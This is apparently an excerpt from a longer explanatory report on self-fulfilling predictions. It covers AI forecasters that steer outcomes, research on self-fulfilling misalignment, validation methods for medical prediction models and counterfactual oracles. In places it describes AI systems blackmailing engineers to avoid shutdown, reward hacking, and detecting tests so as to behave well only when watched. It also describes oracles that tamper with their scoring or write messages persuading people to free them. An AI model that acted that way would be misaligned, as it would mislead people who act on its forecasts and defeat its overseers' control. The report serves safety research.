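### Whether the habit carries over

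A system that learned to steer during training might not do so afterwards. Developers often stop updating a model before they release it, so it receives no further rewards. Testers may also have asked it very different questions from those the public asks.

How much the system steers outcomes depends heavily on what it learned. Suppose a film forecaster has only a little influence during training, so that ten extra points in its forecast add one point to the chance of a profit. For a film with a 60% fixed point, the report that scores best is then 61.3%. A system that learned a fixed habit of adding about a point would look the same in training as one that learned to work out which report will score best given its influence. Now suppose the forecaster becomes famous after its release, and ten extra points add four. The first system will still announce 61.3%, and the actual chance will be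 about 60.5%. The second will announce 80% and raise the actual chance to 68%.

Armstrong expects dangerous manipulation to develop gradually. A predictor that has only made ordinary stock market forecasts is unlikely to produce a highly manipulative one. But people react slightly to ordinary forecasts too, and a system that learns to favour forecasts that do the most to make themselves come true would also learn how people respond. Elaborate manipulation would then be an extension of what it was already doing. This assumes that training rewards the system for the effects of its forecasts, and that the rewards continue for long enough.

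No experiment described here has followed a forecaster from small-scale training to large-scale use. The closest evidence on how far a model's learned tendencies generalize comes from a different kind of self-fulfilling prediction, in which people make predictions about AI.

### Descriptions of AI that make themselves true

Developers first train a language model to predict a huge collection of text, mostly from the internet. After this *pretraining*, they teach it to follow instructions and behave as a helpful assistant, which is called *post-training*. The pretraining text includes novels about murderous computers and research papers on how AI might deceive people. A model may learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave, and then behave that way when someone tells it that it is an AI. The people who predicted the bad behaviour would then have helped to cause it. Researchers call this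 *self-fulfilling misalignment*, with "misalignment" meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on different text. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text from which they had removed most discussion of AI, discarding about 9% of the documents. For the other two, they added invented articles and stories to ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced a dilemma and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

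They then gave each model thousands of short dilemmas with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned. In one dilemma, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Some dilemmas matched the invented documents, and others came from a textbook for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents.

| Text the model learned from | Misaligned choices, matching dilemmas | Misaligned choices, textbook dilemmas |
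|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Invented stories of bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Invented stories of good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good stories help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones harm. The rise from 45% to 51% takes the model only from a slight preference for good behaviour to none, since choosing at random would score 50%. The bad stories made no difference to the model's choices on the textbook dilemmas. The best evidence of harm from existing text is that removing discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices on both sets.

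All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good stories made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra bad stories also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. Adding the bad stories only near the end of pretraining did have a lasting harmful effect.

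The good stories lowered average performance on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. Adding them only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After post-training, 15.2% of choices were misaligned when the stories were added late, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. In a shorter account, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, on the Alignment Forum, the researchers add that harmless further training can partly undo post-training, and the models then drift back towards their earlier rates of misaligned choices.

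Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were far less capable than the leading ones, and that choosing between two answers to a question is not the same as taking an action. They also trained each model only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the idea on a more capable model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' stories about good AIs, another on the same number about bad AIs, and a third on neither. They then gave all three reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, which might have hidden differences between them.

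The three copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' dilemmas, although the gaps were smaller and all three usually chose well. The pattern disappeared on more realistic tests. The copy trained on text about good AIs was less likely to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it, but the copy trained on text about bad AIs did better on a test of concern for human welfare. The three had about the same average score on tests where they carried out tasks, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating.

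In conversation tests, both copies trained on stories did at least as well as the one trained without them. OpenAI suggests that the stories may have made AI behaviour more prominent to the model, however the AIs in them behaved. Alternatively, they may have made it better at recognising a test. The negative result applies to one kind of story, added at one stage of training, and 340 million tokens (word fragments) may have been too few. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the drop from 45% to 9% would carry over to a leading model doing real work.

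The AI Futures Project has a stake in this question because it wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about a possible loss of control over AI. Critics have told its writers that such stories could cause the disasters they describe, and Tice and colleagues based one of their dilemmas on a passage from the scenario. The project replies in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that post-training influences a model's behaviour far more than pretraining does. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, behave much more like the assistant they were trained to be than like the Terminator.

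The reply also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment on *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score without doing the task properly. Researchers trained Claude on fake documents reporting that Claude often reward hacks, and it became more likely to do so. But even simple post-training aimed at behaviour removed most of the effect. The AI Futures Project adds that one more story makes little difference among all the text ever written, and that developers can filter their data if the problem turns out to be serious.

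The OpenAI results support the claim about post-training, since the effects mostly faded. Tice and colleagues' results count against it, because a 25-point gap remained after post-training. But their post-training was simple, and its safety examples mostly covered refusing dangerous requests rather than AIs deceiving people or seeking power.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic believes the original source of this behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*. Later versions of Claude stopped doing it after Anthropic changed the training, but this doesn't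 prove that internet text was the cause, because better training could remove the behaviour wherever it came from.

Self-fulfilling misalignment doesn't need the third premise, since nobody rewards the authors or the model for making the stories come true. It therefore doesn't show that an oracle would learn to steer. On the fourth premise, it suggests that a tendency from training can be strong on questions similar to the training material and almost vanish on realistic tasks.

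### Which premises hold for present systems

The first two premises hold for many systems already in use. People act on language models' answers, and the models are trained on enough information about people to predict some of the effects. Whether the third premise holds depends on how developers train each system.

| System | Does its training reward the effects of its answers? |
|---|---|
| Language model in pretraining on a fixed archive | No |
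| Forecaster trained on questions that are already resolved | No |
| Forecaster trained on open questions, with forecasts kept secret | No, if nobody acts on them |
| Forecaster rewarded on open questions after publishing its forecasts | Yes, if people act on them |
| Chat model rewarded by its users' ratings | Yes, the effects on those users |
| Recommender chosen for its results with live users | Yes |

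A forecaster trained only on resolved questions is the closest thing to the oracle Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had in mind. The argument fails for it unless steering arises by accident or the model imitates another AI that steers. The argument would apply if the developers started rewarding the model for its published forecasts. Recommender systems already meet the first and third premises, and selecting them on live results can favour those that change their users, even if the systems can't represent that effect.

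Most people who ask an AI for a forecast use a chat model, which has usually been trained on human feedback after pretraining. That training rewarded answers that people liked, but probably not forecasts that made the world more predictable. At present, the model's forecasts are therefore more likely to be skewed towards what the user wants to hear than towards steering events. If a founder asks whether a start-up will succeed, for instance, the model may be too encouraging, and the founder may invest more as a result. No one knows whether a tendency to steer events for the sake of accuracy would persist from training into widespread use.

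## How to validate a system whose predictions are acted on

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of some event in each of 400 cases. A tester picks 200 cases at random and releases their forecasts to the people handling each case. The tester seals the other 200 forecasts, so nobody who could affect those cases sees them.

| | Released | Sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 200 |
| Forecast | 70% | 70% |
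| Events | 140 (70%) | 116 (58%) |

The model looks perfectly calibrated on the released cases, but the event occurred in only 58% of the sealed cases, which show roughly what happens without the forecast. Releasing the forecasts therefore added about 12 percentage points, or 24 events. Because the tester chose the cases at random, the only other explanation for the difference is chance. With 200 cases in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 21 points.

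If releasing forecasts makes the predicted event more likely, it helps when the event is a pupil's graduation and does harm when it is a patient's death. Validation therefore has to test separately whether the prediction is correct for a stated course of action, such as continuing life support, and whether people do better when someone uses the model. The radiotherapy model's 50% survival figure was correct for patients with fast-growing tumours who got radiotherapy, but using the model shortened lives. Conversely, a warning system with badly calibrated percentages could save lives by sending nurses to the right beds.

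A retrospective accuracy study, which compares a model's predictions with old records, answers neither question. The patients in the records had various treatments, so a predicted risk of 20% is the risk under whatever treatments their doctors chose. The study also doesn't compare doctors who have the model with doctors who don't. Even so, *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) cites a review that found hardly any evaluations of the medical AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2015 and 2020 took place after the device was in use.

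### Randomising who sees the predictions

Randomly assigning which doctors get a model is the most direct way to find out whether it helps. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of this kind at nine cancer clinics in Pennsylvania. The algorithm estimated each patient's chance of dying within 180 days. The aim was to prompt more "serious illness conversations", in which doctors and patients discuss the prognosis and what the patient wants from treatment.

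The trial used a *stepped-wedge* design, in which every clinic eventually gets the model, but in random order. The researchers combined the two smallest clinics, which left eight groups. For the first four weeks no group had the predictions, and then two more groups started every four weeks. Once a group started, its clinicians received a weekly list of up to six patients with upcoming appointments and the highest predicted risks. They also got a weekly email comparing them with their colleagues and, unless they opted out, a text message on the morning of each listed patient's appointment. At clinics that had not yet started, the algorithm made predictions but the researchers withheld them from the clinicians, much like the sealed forecasts above.

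Conversations took place at 3.6% of high-risk patients' visits before the change and 15.2% after it. Allowing for differences between clinics and periods, the increase was 11.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 15.5). The rate also rose by nearly two percentage points among patients the algorithm hadn't flagged, perhaps because clinicians got used to thinking about prognosis. That spillover is a good reason to randomise whole clinics. If the trial had randomised individual patients instead, the same doctor would have seen both groups, and the comparison would have understated the effect.

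The trial can't show how much of the increase came from the predictions. Clinicians at the waiting clinics already received weekly emails about their performance, but the text messages and the new emails might have worked almost as well with a cruder list of patients.

*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up covering 40 weeks and 20,506 patients, found that the increase lasted. The share of dying patients who received chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Hospital deaths, intensive care admissions and hospice use did not clearly differ.

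The result for chemotherapy is less certain than it looks. The published odds ratio is 0.25 after adjustment for clinic and period. The raw figures, 24 of 231 patients and 72 of 957, give a ratio of about 0.70, so most of the apparent effect depends on the adjustment. All the clinics had the predictions from week 17, so patients from then on had no comparison group from the same weeks.

Neither paper includes survival among its outcomes, so the trial doesn't show whether the predictions of death were partly self-fulfilling. The design is also poorly suited to that question, because the last clinics started after 16 weeks and the algorithm predicts deaths over almost 26 weeks. Even a patient who joined on the first day would have spent part of the prediction period at a clinic that had the predictions. A trial that kept some clinics waiting for a year could compare their death rates with those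 at the other clinics, among patients with the same predicted risk.

The ethics board waived informed consent because prompting a conversation posed minimal risk. It would be much harder to justify randomly giving intensive care doctors an unproven prediction that a patient won't recover, since they might withdraw life support in response. Withholding a model would also be unethical if there is already good evidence that it saves lives. For rare or distant outcomes, a trial may need so many patients or years that the hospital replaces the model before the results arrive.

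### Predicting the outcome of a stated treatment

When a donor liver becomes available, doctors need two predictions for each person on the waiting list: the risk with a transplant and the risk without one. An ordinary model gives neither, because its records mix people who had transplants with people who didn't. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, instead define the risk under a stated treatment plan *a*:

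Pr(Tᵃ < τ | X)

Here X is what the doctors know about the patient, Tᵃ is when the event would happen if the patient followed plan *a*, and τ is the time limit. The study built one model for each plan, using records of 43,190 people on the American liver waiting list. The event was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one.

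These predictions are hard to check because nobody can observe the same patient under both plans. Testing the no-transplant predictions on people who never had a transplant can be misleading, because those people may be unusual. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% risk of a stroke without treatment. Half of them have a worrying scan, which the model doesn't use. Without treatment, 50% of the patients with worrying scans and 10% of the others would have a stroke, so 30% is correct on average. Doctors look at the scans and treat most of the patients with worrying ones.

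| | Worrying scan | Clear scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Left untreated | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Strokes among the untreated | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Weight for each untreated patient | 5 | 1.25 | |
| Weighted strokes | 50 | 10 | 60 |

Only 18% of the untreated patients have strokes, so the model seems to exaggerate the risk. Weighting each untreated patient by 1 divided by their chance of being left untreated corrects this. One in five patients with a worrying scan went untreated, so each of those untreated patients counts as five. The weighted total is 60 strokes among 200 patients, which is the correct 30%.

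Keogh and van Geloven extend this method to treatments that start or stop over time. They end a patient's record when the patient departs from the treatment plan, then give more weight to similar patients who stayed on it. On this test, the liver predictions were close to correct on average, with 0.98 times as many events as predicted without a transplant and 1.06 times as many with one. The models were much better at ranking patients by their risk without a transplant than by their risk after one, scoring 0.75 and 0.56 on a measure similar to the AUC. Surgeons could therefore learn a fair amount from the models about who most needs a liver, but little about who would do best with one.

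The weights depend on assumptions that often fail in hospitals:

- The records must include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors also judged how frail people looked and didn't write it down, the weights will be wrong.
- Every kind of patient must have had some chance of following the plan. The radiotherapy centre treated everyone, so no reweighting of its old records could reveal survival without radiotherapy.
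- The treatment must mean the same thing throughout the records. "Continued life support" may not, if doctors who expect a death also hold back other care.

Keogh and van Geloven ran simulations that broke such assumptions. The weighted estimates were still less biased than those from the obvious method in 58 of 64 comparisons, although some of the errors in calibration were substantial.

In *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023), Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson applied the same reasoning to statins, which lower cholesterol. American guidelines recommend statins for certain people whose risk of a heart attack or stroke without them is above 7.5%. But in a study that follows people for ten years, some participants start taking statins, which lowers the recorded risk. Boyer and colleagues built an ordinary model and one designed to predict risk without statins,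 then measured each model's average squared error in two ways.

| Error measured against | Ordinary model | Model for risk without statins |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| Estimated outcomes if nobody took statins | 0.090 | 0.087 |

The ordinary model does better than the other model on the usual check but worse on the counterfactual check. The differences of 0.003 are small, since each figure has a standard error of 0.003 to 0.006. The estimates in the bottom row combine two supporting models, one of who starts statins and one of the outcomes, and are reliable if either is right. Two simpler estimates of the ordinary model's error are 0.086 and 0.109, which suggests that at least one of the supporting models was wrong. However, all the estimates indicate that both prediction models predict risk without statins less well than the usual check implies.

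In a simulation, Boyer and colleagues could compare the usual check with the correct answer. The check gave an error of 2.9 for the ordinary model and 5.5 for the counterfactual model. The true errors for untreated people were 3.6 for the ordinary model and 1.0 for the counterfactual model, so a developer relying on the usual check would have picked the wrong one.

These methods need no experiment, which may make them the only ethical choice when one treatment is clearly dangerous. They can show whether a prediction is correct for a given treatment, but not whether doctors who see it will make better decisions.

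### Asking doctors what they would have done

A hospital may want to estimate a model's effect before letting it influence any patient's care. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij define the *deployment effect* as the average outcome with the system in use minus the average outcome without it. The *retraining effect* is the same comparison between a new version and the old one. They prove that neither effect can be determined from records of only one of the two conditions being compared without further assumptions, because the same records are consistent with different effects.

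One solution is to record intended actions. Before the model goes into use, one doctor treats the patient without seeing the forecast. A second doctor sees the forecast and only writes down the treatment they would choose. Analysts then use existing records to estimate how similar patients did under that treatment. Once the model is in use, the hospital can instead ask doctors for their treatment plan before showing them the forecast.

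Suppose, again with invented figures, that doctors would treat 20% of a group of patients without the forecast and 60% with it. If 10% of treated patients and 30% of untreated patients have a bad outcome, and the two sets of patients are otherwise alike, the expected rate of bad outcomes falls from 26% to 18%. We can therefore calculate a deployment effect of minus eight percentage points before the model has changed any patient's treatment.

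For this to work, the forecast must affect patients only through the recorded treatment. A forecast that made nurses check on a patient less often would violate this condition. The records must also include anything else that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Doctors might also choose differently on paper than at the bedside.

Boeken and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data. Using the model cut the rate of bad outcomes from about 50% to 3%, and retraining it on the improved outcomes would have undone nearly all of that gain. Their method predicted this loss and estimated it at 47 percentage points. But the simulated system had acted on every high-risk case, so there were no records of what happened to such cases without action. The calculation had to extrapolate from low-risk cases, which worked because the simulated risks followed a simple curve. A hospital that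 follows a strict treatment threshold will have the same gap in its records, and its patients' risks may not follow such a simple curve.

### Keeping a hold-out group

Retraining a model on patients whose care it influenced can make dangerous signs look harmless. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes not using the model on a random group of patients. Doctors give these patients the usual care, and analysts train the next version on their outcomes. Patients who were scored but not treated are not a substitute, since their doctors may have left them untreated because they seemed safe.

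A larger hold-out group makes the next model more accurate, but more patients miss the benefit of the current one. If N is the total number of patients and n is the number held out, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here k₁ is the average loss for a patient without a score, for example the chance of a preventable illness. k₂(n) is the average loss for a patient with a score, and it falls as n grows because the model is trained on more data. The best group size is the n that minimizes the total.

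Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues illustrate this with a real score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. Doctors can give aspirin to women with high scores. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, two methods gave hold-out sets of about 10,300 and 13,300 women, or roughly 3%. These numbers are only a demonstration, because the researchers used synthetic data to estimate how the score improves with more training, and their formula leaves 37% of the risk after aspirin, while the trial they cite found that about 63% remains.

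If a model's squared error is inversely proportional to the amount of training data, the best size for the hold-out group grows with the square root of the population. A health service four times as large needs a group only twice as large, so each patient is half as likely to be in it. Making the group somewhat too large is usually safer than making it too small, because a badly trained model affects everyone outside the group.

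The objection is that some patients go without a useful score for the benefit of later ones. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives expose the whole population to inaccurate scores. That argument is persuasive for tooth decay, one of their examples, where ordinary care is often adequate and a missed case isn't fatal. It is much weaker if a missed warning could kill someone, and they accept that a hold-out group can't be used where leaving even one patient without a score is unacceptable. The method also fails if doctors learn what the model looks for and apply it to patients in the hold-out group. A hospital could assign separate staff to each group, but a small hospital may not have enough staff to do so.

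A hospital with a hold-out group could also calculate and seal scores for those patients. It could then compare patients with the same score inside and outside the group, and keep measuring the model's effect for as long as it uses the model.

### Hiding a test result, or stopping the clock

Researchers studying comatose patients can do the equivalent of sealing a forecast by hiding a new test's result from the treating doctors. Few studies report doing this, and it doesn't remove the influence of older tests. It is also impossible when the treating doctor performs the test, such as shining a light into the patient's eyes, and unethical when the result might reveal something treatable, such as new bleeding on a brain scan.

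If doctors have already withdrawn life support from some patients, analysts can still *censor* those patients' records, which means treating each record as ending when support was withdrawn, with the later outcome unknown. Suppose 100 patients are in a coma on the third day, and doctors withdraw support from 40. Of the other 60, 15 wake up. Counting the 40 as patients who failed to wake gives a recovery rate of 15%. Censoring them gives 15 out of 60, or 25%.

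Either figure could be wrong. If none of the 40 patients taken off support could have woken, the correct rate with continued treatment is 15%. If they had the same prospects as the others, it is 25%. Doctors usually withdraw support from the patients who seem worst off, so simple censoring will tend to overestimate the rate. A model can reduce this error by comparing patients with similar test results, but only if the records include whatever made the doctors pessimistic.

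Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023), in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, compared the two ways of counting withdrawal of life support in 1,254 comatose patients, 29% of whom woke up. The model that counted withdrawal as a failure to wake consistently predicted worse outcomes for patients who were likely to have support withdrawn. The model that censored patients whose support was withdrawn had an average AUC of 0.93 at the hospital where the researchers developed it and 0.83 at another. Those scores can't show that its more optimistic predictions were justified, since nobody knows which of the censored patients would have woken.

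Censoring puts no patient at risk and works on existing records. But it can't help with patients whose support doctors always withdraw, because no similar patients remain on support for comparison. For them, the best evidence comes from hospitals where doctors rarely withdraw support.

### What regulators require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring, exam marking and software for sorting job applications among the high-risk uses. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned some systems that predict whether a particular person will commit a crime.

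The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026, so they do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. The EU delayed the rules partly because the official technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, so developers still have no official standard for showing that they have dealt with feedback loops.

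Article 15's rule on feedback loops will cover only part of the problem, even when it applies. The radiotherapy model learned nothing new, and the harm came from the hospital acting on a fixed set of predictions.

US FDA guidance from December 2024 lets manufacturers of medical AI get planned changes authorised in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes, how it will test them, and their expected benefits and risks. This makes regular retraining easier, so the choice of test matters. The retrained radiotherapy model would pass if the manufacturer tested only its accuracy on recent patients, but including a hold-out group could reveal the extra deaths.

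### Testing an AI forecaster

The same methods could test an AI system that forecasts elections, bank failures or company profits. Xie and colleagues note that a low error may mean that the system accurately captures a process, or that it pushed the process towards its forecast. To tell these apart, a tester could collect forecasts on many questions, release a random half and seal the rest until the outcomes are known.

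For events with about an even chance of happening, a tester would need roughly 10,000 questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as two percentage points. Related questions would also have to go in the same group. If a published forecast starts a run on one bank, depositors may panic at another whose forecast is sealed, just as the cancer doctors changed their behaviour towards patients the algorithm hadn't flagged. A tester also can't learn much this way about a one-off event, such as whether a particular war will begin.

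A difference between the released and sealed groups would show that the forecasts change events, but not that the system chose them for that purpose, since an honest forecast can also start a bank run. To test for steering, a tester could plant an opportunity to influence an outcome, such as a simulated bank with the response function from the first section, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true. The tester tells the system that it will be scored with a proper scoring rule that favours high fixed points, then repeats the test with the mirror-image rule. If the forecast moves from about 90% to about 10% while the bank stays the same, the system is choosing its forecast for the score.

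A tester could also ask the same question twice, saying once that the answer will be published and once that it will stay sealed. Different answers wouldn't prove steering, because an honest forecaster should allow for the effects of publication, so the tester would have to check whether the published answers were correct. The film analyst's exaggerated forecast of 80%, for example, came true only 68% of the time.

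All of these planted tests rely on the system behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. A capable model might detect a test from the bank's odd name, an unrealistically neat response function, or a question phrased as no real customer would phrase it. It could then answer honestly in the test and steer outcomes elsewhere, so good test results would be weak evidence of how it handles real requests. Testers can make the scenarios more realistic, but it would be indefensible to let a system influence a real bank or election to see what it does.

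Random sealing is less vulnerable to this problem, because the tester can use real questions and choose at random which answers to seal after the system has given them. The system therefore can't tailor an answer to whether it will be sealed or released. It might still answer more carefully while it expects some of its forecasts to be sealed, so the tester would need to keep sealing some for as long as people use the system.

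## Scoring answers on outcomes they cannot affect

Developers could use sealed forecasts for training as well as testing. If they score only the answers that nobody reads, the system can't raise its score by influencing readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed this design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) and called it a *counterfactual oracle*.

### How the counterfactual oracle works

1. Someone asks a question whose answer a machine can check later, such as whether a film will make a profit.
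2. The oracle answers, but nobody sees the answer yet.
3. A random event called an *erasure* happens with a small probability, say 1%.
4. If the erasure happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
5. If the erasure doesn't happen, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

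In the earlier film example, the analyst scored best by exaggerating, because a higher forecast brought in larger audiences. Suppose the film has a 40% chance of profit if nobody reads a forecast. With a 1% erasure rate, the oracle's expected reward is

0.01 × (average score if the answer is erased) + 0.99 × 0

| Answer | Actual chance if people read it | Average score if developers score read answers | Average score after an erasure | Counterfactual oracle's expected reward |
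|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | 0.472 | 0.52 | 0.0052 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0.44 | 0.0044 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.536 | 0.20 | 0.0020 |

The counterfactual oracle does best by answering 40%, the true chance if nobody reads its answer. Its influence on readers, however strong, doesn't change the best answer, because the oracle scores zero whenever people read its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also considered a much worse danger. They assumed that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle from its restrictions, after which it could get the highest possible reward. A counterfactual oracle gains nothing by writing such an answer, because by the time people read the answer, the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero.

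### Answers that become wrong when people read them

If people read the oracle's 40% forecast, the film's actual chance of profit becomes 52%. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this kind of error by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network learned to predict the unread cases almost perfectly, but the predictions that people read were about 23% too low. A public prediction of 10.5 would have been correct for this company, but the training did not reward the network for finding such predictions.

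The error can be much larger. On the commuters' road, the chance of a jam is 80% if drivers see no forecast and take their usual route. A counterfactual oracle would announce 80%, drivers would avoid the road, and the chance would fall to 20%. No single public forecast is correct on this road, but the chance of a jam without a forecast is still well defined.

For a warning, people need a prediction of what would happen if no one saw it. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to prove wrong. A town that asks how many people a flood will kill needs to know how many would die without a warning, so that it can prevent those deaths.

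But the design removes only the reward for steering outcomes, so an honest answer could still be self-fulfilling. In the discussion of Michaël Trazzi's post *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, one participant hoped that such accidental effects would be small, because the oracle isn't searching for self-fulfilling answers. That seems reasonable for films, but it is less reassuring for a patient on life support, where one pessimistic answer could decide the outcome.

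### Questions that need a commitment

Suppose a doctor asks whether a new treatment will work, but will use it only after reading an encouraging answer. If the answer is erased, the patient doesn't get the treatment, so the automatic system has no result to score the answer against. Armstrong and O'Rourke reply that someone must test the treatment whenever an erasure happens. These tests amount to a small clinical trial.

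This commitment would be hard to keep in intensive care. To train an oracle to predict whether comatose patients would wake up with continued treatment, a hospital would have to keep treating every patient whose answer it erased. Otherwise, the oracle could learn to repeat the mistakes of older tests.

Armstrong later ran a contest for good questions to ask an oracle. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual design were questions about what people would have achieved if they had done difficult work themselves. For example, a mathematician could ask for the proof that a team would write in a year. If the answer were erased, the team would have to spend the year trying to write the proof.

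### Learning from rare erasures

Each erasure leaves someone without an answer, so developers would want erasures to be rare. But the oracle learns only from erased answers. If 1% of answers were erased, it would take about 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 scored answers, and some outcomes would not be known for months.

Trazzi's post also prompted the objection that the zeros could mislead a learning system, since good and bad answers both earn zero 99% of the time. Participants suggested skipping the training update when people read an answer, instead of training on a score of zero. They also suggested training the oracle on old questions first, then using erasures to keep it up to date.

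Erasures have an advantage over training only on an archive, because a system trained that way might treat live questions differently from old ones. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed picking training cases at random after the system has answered. If the system can't predict which cases will be picked, it can't give one kind of answer in training and another in use. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explained that an erasure is the same kind of random selection. The oracle therefore can't tell training from use, but its answers may still become inaccurate once people read them.

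*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) argues that a system that predicts the next item in a sequence, rather than pursuing rewards, could work the same way. In Holtman's version, erasures happen only in the oracle's model of the world, so nobody loses a real answer. The oracle's accuracy then depends on how well the model describes something that never actually happens.

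### Repeated questions and other oracles

After an erasure, people may ask another oracle the same question. If the first oracle expects this, it will predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule out asking again after an erasure. In the comments on Armstrong's post *Oracle paper*, a reader suggested that the oracle could instead assume that all its future answers would be erased too. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then base its answers on a very unlikely world, in which the person asking was probably frustrated and behaving strangely. At a 1% erasure rate, the chance of three erasures in a row is one in a million.

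A ban on repeated questions would be hard to enforce. Rubi and Johannes note in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that people might rephrase a question or split it into parts, and that answers to related questions can reveal information about an erased one.

They also imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its own answer but people read the other's. If the oracles were instead forecasting the bank run from the first section, each would adjust its answer to the effect of the other's, and they could end up near 10% or near 90%, like the newspaper that kept correcting its forecast. Neither gains by influencing its own readers, but together they can still arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast. The companies could prevent this by agreeing to erase both answers at the same time.

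An oracle could instead predict what would happen in a world where no oracles can exist. Rubi and Johannes think such a world might still produce useful AI safety research, but it would be a poor guide to policy in a world that has advanced AI. Nobody knows how to train this kind of oracle either, because developers can't observe outcomes in that world.

Another objection, from the comments on *Oracle paper*, is that an oracle might treat its own answer as evidence of what similar oracles have already done. If it writes a message urging people to free all oracles, others like it have probably written one too, and one of them may already be free and able to release it before it shuts down. This objection doesn't require one oracle to influence another, but it applies only if the system chooses its answers by that kind of reasoning.

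### Tampering with the erasure or the score

The reward calculation assumes that the oracle can't affect the erasure rate or the scoring machine. If it could, it would have a reason to. Under the quadratic score, an honest answer earns at least 0.5 on average after an erasure and zero otherwise, so the oracle would gain from more frequent erasures. If the score were minus the squared error, no answer could earn more than zero, so the oracle would gain by preventing erasures.

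Dai originally argued that tampering couldn't happen if a secure system stored the answer and measured its distance from the outcome. Alex Turner objected that the scoring machine is a physical object in the same world as the oracle, and that making it hard to hack would still leave an oracle looking for ways to hack it. Christiano replied that ordinary training wouldn't push the oracle towards hacking, so the danger would come from a trained oracle with a goal its developers hadn't intended.

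This exchange changed Dai's mind. Two systems could behave identically throughout training even if one aims to give accurate answers and the other aims for a low recorded error. The second would tamper with the record if it got the chance. Even the first might try to change the outcome to match its answer. Dai concluded that developers need a system that acts as if it could not affect the outcome, even when it can, and called this a rather unnatural kind of agent.

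Armstrong faced a similar objection in the comments on *Oracle paper*. A reader suggested that an oracle could give the same harmful answer to every question, since someone would eventually read it. Armstrong replied that the reward covers only one question at a time, so the oracle would have no incentive to influence later ones. When the reader asked whether he was just assuming that the AI would "play nice", he answered that developers choose the reward and can define it this way. He is right about that, but developers can't be sure that the trained system will pursue only that reward.

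### Choosing from a fixed list

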